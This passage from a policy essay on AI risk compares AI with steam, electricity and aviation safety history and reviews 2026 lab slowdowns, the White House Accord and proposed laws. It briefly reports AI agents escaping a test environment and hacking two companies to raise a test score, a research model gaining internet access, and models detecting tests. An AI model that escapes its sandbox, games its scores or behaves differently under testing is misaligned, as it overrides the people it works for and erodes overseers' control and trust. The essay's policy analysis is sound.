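where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what removing all that risk is worth, in years of GDP. In the main case this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. With a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, it is 0.3, and it isn't.

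The least certain number here is ξ, because nobody knows what so much money would achieve. Even 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, and there are not enough safety researchers to spend it well. The calculation is better evidence that present spending is too low than that 8.1% is the right target.

### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute is partly about which harms can be reversed. People who trust trial and error tend to think of products such as hiring software, which a company can withdraw. Their opponents think of published weights, an engineered virus, or an AI system that resists being switched off. Both may be right about their own examples, and if so, no single speed is right for all of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting less dangerous sectors adopt AI freely while keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until a set date.

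They also disagree about how much warning there will be. If small accidents come years before large ones, people can learn from them in time. OpenAI paused some of its training in September 2026 after its agents exceeded their instructions, which shows that a single company can react quickly. A legislature that needs 40 months to act can't rely on a warning that comes six months ahead. AI that hides its aims might give no warning.

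Better evidence could settle those questions, but not the question of how much the lives of future people matter. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments needn't answer it before they act, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They also object to one well-known argument for longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important things we can do. They say the argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which no democracy could adopt as policy.

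Giving future people more weight does not always favour caution either. In Jones's second model, when AI makes incomes unlimited, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable extinction risk from 7% to 3% if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many more generations would enjoy the longer lives.

Delaying advanced AI would also lead to deaths that it could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, a one-year delay would result in 30 million more deaths. Counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would save only 100,000 lives a year, a reduction of about 0.001 points would be enough. Someone who also counts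 future generations would accept the delay for a smaller reduction, provided that the delay only postponed the longer lives AI would bring and did not prevent them.

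## AI beside steam, electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Whether trial and error can make AI safe depends partly on how long people take to learn from their mistakes. Steam power and electricity were both dangerous at first, and their histories show how long that learning took. Economists class both as *general-purpose technologies*, a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg made popular in a 1995 paper. They gave three criteria:

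1. The technology spreads to most of the economy.
2. It keeps improving.
3. It makes research more productive in the industries that use it, so that they produce inventions of their own.

Electric motors, for example, saved factories some energy, but they also let engineers design better factories.

How far AI has spread depends on what we count as using it. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) compares several surveys. The US Census Bureau found in March 2026 that about 17% of American firms used AI, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025. The Census Bureau samples firms of all sizes, and McKinsey's responses come mainly from large ones. In a Gallup poll in late 2025, half of American workers said they had used AI at work, but only 13% used it every day. Even so, AI has spread much faster than electricity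 did. In 1889, six years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors provided about 0.3% of the power driving machines in American factories.

AI has also kept improving. A $299 graphics chip sold in 2024 could do about 59 times as many calculations per dollar as a $349 one sold in 2007, and developers have found ways to train models with far fewer calculations.

The evidence that AI leads to inventions in other industries is thinner. Baily and colleagues point to software that writes and tests code, handles hospital paperwork or helps robots navigate. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted patents that use generative AI from 2000 to 2023 and found 32,780 in software, 5,994 in the life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance, according to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*. These counts show where people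 are trying to use AI, but many patents never lead to a useful product.

AI is probably a general-purpose technology, but so are many other technologies. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that one list includes lasers and the factory system, and worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand". We can't infer from the label how quickly AI will change the economy or how much harm it will do on the way. The histories of particular technologies are more useful for that.

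### Why electric factories took forty years to pay

In a 1990 article, the economist Paul David asked why computers had done so little for productivity, and found a parallel in electricity. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) reports that in 1900, about twenty years after Edison's light bulb and first power stations, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. Neither figure reached 50% until around the 1920s.

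The delay had a lot to do with how factories worked. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical steam-powered factory. A single engine turned long iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling on every floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories used several motors, each driving a group of machines. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the others. But a factory built for steam still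 worked, so replacing it often didn't pay. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of factory.

The benefits came suddenly after that long wait. According to figures in Devine's article, output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919, and by 72% in the next ten years. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. They attribute the change partly to electricity and partly to changes in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to use each worker's time well.

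A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts. In a 2021 paper on the *productivity J-curve*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described how reorganising work around a new technology distorts official statistics. If a company's 100 workers each make one unit a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising its work around AI, output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians don't count a better way of working as output. The next year all 100 return to production and make 130 units. Measured productivity rises by 44%, though the company makes only 30% more than at the start. The statistics first understate the progress and then overstate it, and a graph of measured productivity dips before it rises, like a J.

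American productivity growth in 2026 has been good but not extraordinary. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year. AI may have contributed to the overall growth, but the figures do not yet resemble those of the 1920s.

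The J-curve could explain why the gains are still modest, but it can fit almost any result, since weak figures would mean that companies are still investing and strong ones that the investment has begun to raise productivity. Economists need separate evidence of how much companies spend on reorganising to test it. Baily and colleagues report that companies in four industries were trying out AI, and that some efforts had disappointed so far.

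AI could bring benefits sooner than electricity did, because a company can start using it without constructing a building. Changing how people work will probably be the slow part, especially where regulation or a shortage of skills hinders it. Electricity is therefore a reasonable guide to how slowly AI may change hospitals and factories, but not to the dangers that arise as soon as a model exists.

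### What Cornish engineers gained by sharing

Steam power offers a well-documented case of competitors who did better by publishing. The copper and tin mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, needed engines to pump out water, and coal was expensive there because it came by sea from Wales. James Watt's 1769 design used much less coal than earlier engines. Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mine owners a third of their fuel savings and used Watt's patent, which lasted until 1800, to stop others from improving the engine. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, concludes that the patent did great harm to innovation in steam power.

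The end of the patent was not enough to restart progress. For about ten years the mine owners were content to save on royalties and neglected their engines. Then, in 1811, a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report on each engine's design, operation and performance. At about the same time, the engineer Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine in Cornwall and let anyone copy it.

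Engineers measured an engine's *duty*, the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal.

| Engine | Duty, in millions |
|---|---|
| Best engine of the older type, 1772 | 9.45 |
| Watt's engine, once fully developed | 26 |
| Average Cornish engine, about 1821 | 28 |
| Average Cornish engine, 1844 | over 50 |
| Best Cornish engines, 1844 | over 100 |

By 1844 the average Cornish engine needed little more than half as much coal as in 1821 to do the same work. The improvement came from many small changes that nobody could credit to one inventor. Cornish engineers also largely stopped patenting. Nuvolari reports in *Data for engineering design* that their share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.4% up to 1812 to 0.9% between 1813 and 1852.

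We can't tell how much of this came from the reports and how much from Trevithick's design. But no theory could yet predict how well an engine would work, so the best way to find out was to compare many engines. AI researchers are in a similar position, which is one reason shared tests like ImageNet helped them so much.

Cornwall's mine owners had an unusual reason to share their steam engines' results in a monthly report. Many held stakes in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. The engineers benefited too, because they worked on one job at a time and a good result in the report helped them get the next one. Owners of steam engines in the textile districts of northern England discussed a similar scheme, but nothing came of it. AI labs resemble Cornwall's engineers when they publish test scores to win customers, but unlike the mine owners, they usually lose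 business when they help a rival improve.

### What two investment manias left behind

Railways attracted so much money in Britain in the 1840s that people still call the period the Railway Mania. In 1846, Parliament passed more than 250 acts for new lines. Spending on construction reached about £44 million in 1847, or 7% of national income. Railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two thirds of their value by 1850. Companies never built about a third of the approved lines. But Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway by the end of 1850, up from about 2,000 at the start of 1844, and passengers could use them whether or not the first shareholders got their money back.

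Something similar happened after a 1996 law opened American telephone markets to more competition. Telecom companies invested more than $500 billion in about five years, much of it borrowed. In July 2002 Michael Powell, the head of the telecom regulator, told the Senate that the industry had lost about $2 trillion in stock-market value and nearly 500,000 jobs in two years. The companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. Later owners bought much of it cheaply and used it to carry growing internet traffic.

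AI spending is smaller as a share of the economy than railway spending was. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of about $800 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. That is a little under 3% of American GDP, and not all of it was for AI or spent in America. AI shares also fell much less in the autumn of 2026 than railway shares did in the 1840s.

A full AI crash might leave less behind, however. Railway lines and fibre-optic cables can stay useful for decades, but AI chips go out of date quickly. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell design ran language models about four times as fast as its predecessor while using similar power. Buildings, power connections and published methods would last longer than the chips.

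People often cite both manias to argue that bubbles should be tolerated, because investors lost money but the public kept the networks. That argument is fair for financial risks, but it doesn't justify endangering the public.

### Boilers on the western rivers

The closest parallel to a shared safety problem in AI may be the frequent boiler explosions aboard steamboats on the Mississippi and other western rivers of the United States. By one estimate, explosions on American steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848.

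Part of the cause was mechanical. On most boats, the engine that turned the paddle wheels also drove the pumps that fed water to the boiler. When a boat stopped at a dock, the pumps stopped too, but the crew kept the fire burning to save time later. The water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed metal, and the boiler could burst. Engineers knew low water was dangerous but didn't understand why, and some had trained for only three months.

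Passengers couldn't inspect a boiler before they bought a ticket, and lawsuits did little to make owners careful. Many owners, like the start-up in the earlier example, were too poor to pay for the damage a disaster would cause. Starting with Alabama in 1826, several states passed inspection laws, but each law applied only to travel within that state and had almost no effect, according to *The Future Of An Explosion* in Invention & Technology.

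Congress acted mainly after disasters. A steamboat explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824, but the bill that followed failed. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60. Instead of passing a law, the government paid for research at the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, whose team blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved a popular theory that water turned into explosive hydrogen inside the boiler, and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. But only 500 copies of the report were printed at first, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

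In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress then passed the first federal safety regulation. The table, based on *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), compares it with the 1852 law that replaced most of it.

| | Law of 1838 | Law of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid the inspector | the boat's owner, $5 for each inspection | the government |
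| What the inspector checked | no set criteria | a yearly test with water at 1.5 times working pressure |
| Limit on pressure | none | 110 pounds per square inch |
| Engineers | no licence | inspectors could license them |
| Equipment | few requirements | safety valves, one of them locked, and enough water for the boiler |
| If a boiler exploded | courts presumed negligence | no such presumption |

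Under the first boiler inspection law, an inspector's only pay for the job was the fee from the owner, so he had little reason to upset him. Even an honest inspection was nearly useless without a pressure test, because a weak boiler could look sound.

The owners' attitude to the second law may be the most useful detail for AI. Owners on the western rivers wanted the inspection system changed, partly so that the government would pay for it. They also pushed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma, since each owner could save money by hiring an unqualified engineer, but all of them suffered if travellers became afraid of steamboats. The law also dropped the presumption of negligence, which the owners had disliked.

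### What the second law achieved

Langlois and colleagues compared explosions with the distance passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. The averages below are calculated from their yearly figures. The averages exclude 1838, the year of the first law, and count only boiler explosions, not fires or collisions.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per year |
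|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before any federal law | 2.6 | 22 | 51 |
| 1839–1852, under the weak law | 0.9 | 9 | 111 |
| 1853–1860, under the stronger law | 0.2 | 3 | 72 |

Steam travel became safer per mile long before Congress passed an effective law, as boilermakers learned from experience and better pumps and gauges spread. But annual deaths doubled because so many more people travelled. Defenders of the market could correctly point to the falling rate, and its critics to the rising number of deaths. The same could happen with AI if models become more reliable while people use them for far more tasks.

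The law of 1838 had no measurable effect beyond the existing trend, but the law of 1852 did. From the pattern before the 1852 law, Langlois and colleagues estimated that about 130 explosions would have occurred over eight years without it, whereas about 47 did. If each prevented explosion would have killed ten people, the average for 1839–1852, the law saved more than 800 lives.

That number is uncertain, partly because the paper is a first draft and extends an old trend into years when much else was changing. Shortly before 1852, many boats had added a separate pump that kept supplying the boiler with water at the dock. In 1849 the government had printed 10,000 copies of a report summarising the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. The effects of the two are hard to separate, because inspectors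 need to know what makes a boiler burst.

The second law did not prevent the worst disaster either, the explosion of the *Sultana* near Memphis in April 1865. It killed more than 1,100 people, many of them Union soldiers returning from prison camps. The boat was carrying several times as many people as allowed and had left port with a hastily patched boiler. According to Design World, an engineering magazine, the heavy load made the boat sway, which splashed water against hot metal in its boilers.

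### Insurers, codes and the growth of safety

The steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers, and for decades private inspectors did much of the work to make them safer. In 1855, engine users in Manchester founded an association that inspected its members' boilers and reported on their safety and efficiency, as the Cornish reports had done for engines. Only a small share of users joined. In 1866, a company in Hartford, Connecticut, combined inspection with insurance. An insurer that has to pay for an explosion has good reason to inspect carefully, and it can refuse to cover a bad boiler. But the insurance was voluntary, so the owners who most needed an inspection could avoid one.

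After a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, the state adopted detailed, compulsory rules for factory boilers in 1907. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then wrote a code for building boilers, first published in 1915, which other states gradually made law.

Electrical safety improved sooner because insurers were already paying for the fires that early electric lighting caused in the 1880s. In 1893 insurers sent a young engineer, William Merrill, to check the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year, with their support, he opened a laboratory, now called UL, to test electrical products. A national wiring code followed in 1897. Insurers could charge more for a building that didn't meet the code, and cities wrote it into their own rules.

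Aircraft manufacturers and airlines asked for regulation because people were afraid to fly. An aeroplane crash first killed a passenger in 1908. In 1926 Congress required the government to license pilots and certify aircraft. Independent investigators later began examining each serious crash, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, usually without being punished. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that, worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

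| Technology in the United States | First serious harm | First effective rules | Years between | What brought the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816, explosion of the *Washington* | 1852 | 36 | repeated disasters, better knowledge and support from owners |
| Factory boilers | 1850, an explosion in New York that killed more than 60 | 1907 | 57 | the Brockton explosion |
| Electrical wiring | early 1880s, fires | 1897 | about 15 | insurers' losses |
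| Passenger aircraft | 1908, first passenger death | 1926 | 18 | an industry that needed public trust |

The exact length of each delay depends on what we count as serious harm and effective rules. Aviation rules, for example, kept improving for decades after 1926. But the delays were shortest where accidents cost a rich, organised group money, as happened with insurers and aircraft makers. Where the victims were mainly passengers and factory workers, effective rules came only after many more deaths.

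### What is different about AI

AI already has some of the oversight that earlier technologies lacked. EU duties for developers of general-purpose models began less than three years after the release of ChatGPT, and government institutes test some of the leading models. But the history of boilers shows that an early rule may not be effective. Under the law Congress passed in 1838, inspectors depended on the owners for their income and had no standard to apply, and Congress did not correct these problems until 1852.

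AI models are also harder to inspect than steamboat boilers. A boiler that holds 1.5 times its working pressure in a test will probably hold its normal pressure on the river. Nobody has an equivalent safety margin for AI models, and some models can now detect when someone is testing them. AI testing today may be closer to boiler testing in the 1830s, when governments needed to fund research before they could write a good test.

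Steam boilers burst one at a time, so when a bad design killed people on one boat, others had a chance to learn from it. AI models can be copied, so millions of people can use the same model on the day of its release, and they all get the same flaw. Copying also speeds up repairs, because a developer can correct a model on its own servers for everyone at once, whereas owners had to replace boilers one by one. Developers can't do this for copies of open-weight models that people have downloaded and run themselves.

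AI can also speed up its own development to a degree that steam and electricity could not. Steam engines helped mine the coal and make the iron for more steam engines, but people still had to design and build each one. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, there is less time to learn from each generation of models. The steamboat engine, by contrast, had matured by the late 1830s, so inspectors in 1852 could write rules for a machine that was hardly changing.

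Earlier technologies usually harmed people and property near the machine. A boiler explosion killed passengers, crew and people on the dock, and a wiring fire burned a building or a few streets. An attacker can use AI against people in another country, and insurers may not know whose policy covers the damage. Aviation is closer to AI, since a crash can kill people on the ground, but investigators can usually find out whose aircraft it was.

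### Which lessons carry over

Some of these lessons apply whatever the size of the harm. Inspectors should be financially independent of the companies they inspect. Tests need a clear standard that products can fail, and the public should be able to compare the results. Research into the causes of accidents is worth funding before anyone agrees on rules, because it improves both the rules and the products. A careful company may even want regulation that also binds its less careful rivals.

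Insurance works only when accidents happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. If one boiler in 1,000 explodes each year, a company that insures 10,000 boilers sees about ten explosions a year. It soon learns which designs are dangerous and what to charge for them. An insurer can't learn this way about a disaster that has never happened. Insurers could therefore help with coding agents that delete files, but not much with the loss of control over a very capable system.

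Waiting for better evidence is also reasonable only while each accident is limited. Americans had about 150 boiler explosions on the western rivers between 1839 and 1852 before they got a law that worked. Many people died because of the delay, but the country could still correct its mistake. The same delay would be far more dangerous if a single AI accident could be as bad as all those explosions together, or could not be reversed. Collingridge's dilemma would also be worse, because the evidence for a rule might come only from the disaster that the rule should have prevented.

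Near misses can teach some of the same lessons as accidents. A pilot who reports that two aircraft came too close can help prevent a future collision. AI developers could learn in the same way when an agent exceeds its instructions but does no damage, if they notice and tell others about it. Pilots report their mistakes partly because reporting usually protects them from punishment. A lab that reports a near miss may instead give its rivals an advantage, so it needs a stronger reason to report.

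## What voluntary restraint and common rules can change

A lab may help its rivals by reporting a near miss, and even more by slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic still both held back some of their work in the second half of 2026, though no law required it.

OpenAI has twice paused training after a safety incident. In July it revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In response, it paused reinforcement learning (the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks for a score) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical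 capabilities* (2026). The company also monitored its research models more closely, which takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The delay, which did not follow an incident, was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later ones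 more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of the most senior people in capability research.

### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers slightly too low.

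Amodei and Lifland measure different things. Amodei compares the delay with a lab's lead, and a lab that is three months ahead gives up half its lead by waiting six weeks. Lifland asks how much later dangerous AI will arrive, given that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If the next model would make Anthropic's researchers 6% faster, then by going without it for 42 days they lose 6% of 42 days' progress, or about two and a half days. A delay can therefore set a company back a lot in the market while hardly postponing the danger.

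However, Anthropic's main aim was not to postpone the danger. If the extra weeks prevent a theft of the weights or reveal a serious flaw, the benefit could be far larger than that of a three-day postponement.

The 14-day wait could achieve more, despite sounding smaller, because it applies to each new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

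Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers to safety work was a real sacrifice.

### What one careful lab can achieve

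Gan calculated what happens when one of three racing labs slows down and the other two then choose whatever pace suits them. Before the slowdown, each lab spends 50% of its compute on capability research and the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one lab slows | Risk if a rule binds all three | Share of the rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
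|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down a little because they are now more confident of winning. With the careful lab almost out of contention, each has about an even chance of winning the prize instead of one in three. A month's head start now raises a rival's expected payoff by about 2.25%, down from 2.5%, so it has slightly less reason to hurry. If the prize were small compared with the rest of a lab's value, the rivals might speed up instead, because a head start changes the odds more between two evenly matched labs than among three.

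One lab's restraint could achieve more if its rivals responded by holding back too. This can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can stop when they see each other stop, but not in Gan's, where labs choose a pace once and keep to it.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when another lab does, the commenter argued, Anthropic makes the world less safe by dropping out. That follows from the numbers, but staff at every lab can believe that their own company is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, no lab will stop.

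### Could rivals agree to slow down?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reports that the signers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that they said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The petition is good evidence that many insiders think they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, though the signers were self-selected and don't represent all staff.

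Competition law is one reason the companies can't make the agreement themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between American companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing whatever the justification, but they judge many other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies this more lenient test to qualifying joint research and standard-setting. Labs that agree on how to test for dangerous abilities therefore face less legal risk than labs that agree to delay better products.

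Two older cases suggest that good intentions would not be enough to protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

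Companies do not need an agreement with each other to obey a law that slows all of them, and they are generally allowed to lobby together for such a law. Petitioning the government is therefore legally safer than making a private pact. Congress could also exempt agreements about pace from competition law while keeping the ban on price fixing. Gan's model supports treating agreements about pace differently from price fixing, but Gan does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

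Any agreement also needs a way to detect cheating, because a lab that secretly speeds up improves its odds of winning just as it would in an open race. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, and a run that needs 100,000 chips for a year would be hard to hide. But labs use the same kinds of chips for capability research, safety research and customers, so inspectors would need a lab's internal records to know how it divided them. A fixed limit on computing power would also weaken over time. If methods keep improving at their past rate, labs could do eight times as much within the same limit after two years.

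Outside evaluators with access to staff and records could check how labs use their chips. METR's staff already work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside OpenAI to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Checking compliance with a limit on the pace of development would be a new task. If labs could shut evaluators out for reporting a breach, the evaluators would depend on the companies they inspect, as did the steamboat inspectors whom the owners paid.

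### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI, dates from 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should establish:

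1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

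The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with the companies to regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's text says the measures may later become law, but it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI or require them to publish the audits.

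Gan argues that audits alone will not slow the race, because each lab still chooses how much compute to use for capability research and still loses ground if it delays. Audits might lead labs to put more effort into safety. But even when every lab uses a quarter of its compute for safety, racing labs in Gan's model face a 54% risk, compared with 4% if a common rule also sets their pace.

This argument treats safety and speed as more separate than they are in real companies. OpenAI says its stricter security standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Audits would also slow development if an auditor could stop a training run until the company fixed a fault. The accord requests that companies fix the faults auditors find, but it gives nobody outside a company the power to halt its work until it does.

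### What each legal tool corrects

The main legal tools deal with different causes of the problem, so one can't simply replace another.

| Tool | What it corrects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Developers ignore damage to other people | A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, and courts may not trace the harm |
| Testing before release | Customers and the public can't judge how dangerous a model is | It misses dangers inside the lab, and models may behave differently in tests |
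| Limits on speed | Each lab gains by arriving first | They delay benefits and don't bind foreign rivals |
| Evaluators inside companies | Officials and rivals can't see what a lab is doing | Evaluators can report a danger but need somebody else to act on it |
| Subsidies for safety research | Safety findings are a public good | Labs may respond to better safety by moving faster |

In Gan's model, even if perfect liability made each lab account for all the danger from its own research, labs would still compete for the prize, with a 33% risk of catastrophe. Real liability would achieve less, because no lab in the model could pay damages after a catastrophe. Liability should work better for ordinary accidents, where victims can identify the developer and the developer can pay.

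A rule that required testing only before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. That incident is a strong reason for rules to cover training and internal use as well.

One way to limit the speed of AI development is to make labs wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

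As a stronger limit, Amodei would let the government block models that reach certain levels of ability before safety has kept up. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that labs use for AI research. He thinks officials can't yet judge reliably whether a powerful model is safe, so decisions to block one will always be open to dispute. A cap is easier to state as a number, but it slows harmless research as well as dangerous research.

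### Proposals before Congress

Amodei wants a federal law with five parts. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block releases and internal work that posed an unacceptable risk. Evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The other two parts are the waiting period and the limits on models that are too capable for their safeguards.

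Amodei's proposal for AI rules is an early outline, not a bill. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the new rules.

OpenAI also supports slowing development in some way. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for labs to act jointly and for governments to change the labs' incentives and help monitor them, but leaves the details for later. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to document the safety of a frontier model before they continue its reinforcement learning.

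The bills that Amodei supports by name are about China, and none of them would slow an American lab. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies them as the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills, which Congress could pass as part of the annual defence bill. They would press allies to match American limits on chip-making equipment, give Congress more control over chip sales to China, and require ways to check where exported chips are.

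Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Lotz reports growing calls for new restrictions. Trump could still veto them.

### Entrenched companies and lost benefits

Rules can protect the companies that already lead. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* points out that monitoring on OpenAI's scale raises the cost of entering the market. Fixed costs are hardest on small companies. If audits and inspections cost $20 million a year, they take 0.2% of a $10 billion computing budget but 20% of a $100 million one. A limit that binds every company equally could also keep the current leaders ahead, because no rival could speed up to overtake them.

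Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rules only near the frontier and paying for the inspections. Followers would be free to catch up, so a limit on speed might hurt the leaders most. Such a limit could also leave more computing power for customers. The leaders also don't act as if every rule would help them. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Still, a law that leaves two or three companies in charge of the most powerful AI could be dangerous even if those companies raced less.

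People may also die while they wait for better AI, which Amodei gives as one reason not to stop development. Suppose AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would save a million lives a year. Delaying it by five months, the top of Lifland's range for the longer waiting period, would mean about 400,000 more deaths. The rule would prevent more deaths than it caused, counting only people alive today, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.005 percentage points.

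That is a tiny reduction, but nobody can show that a waiting period would achieve it. The result depends on what researchers do with the time. A waiting period harms patients less than a ban on release, because doctors can use a new model at once. The lab waits before using it for AI research, so the delay affects only later models.

### China and the case for an international agreement

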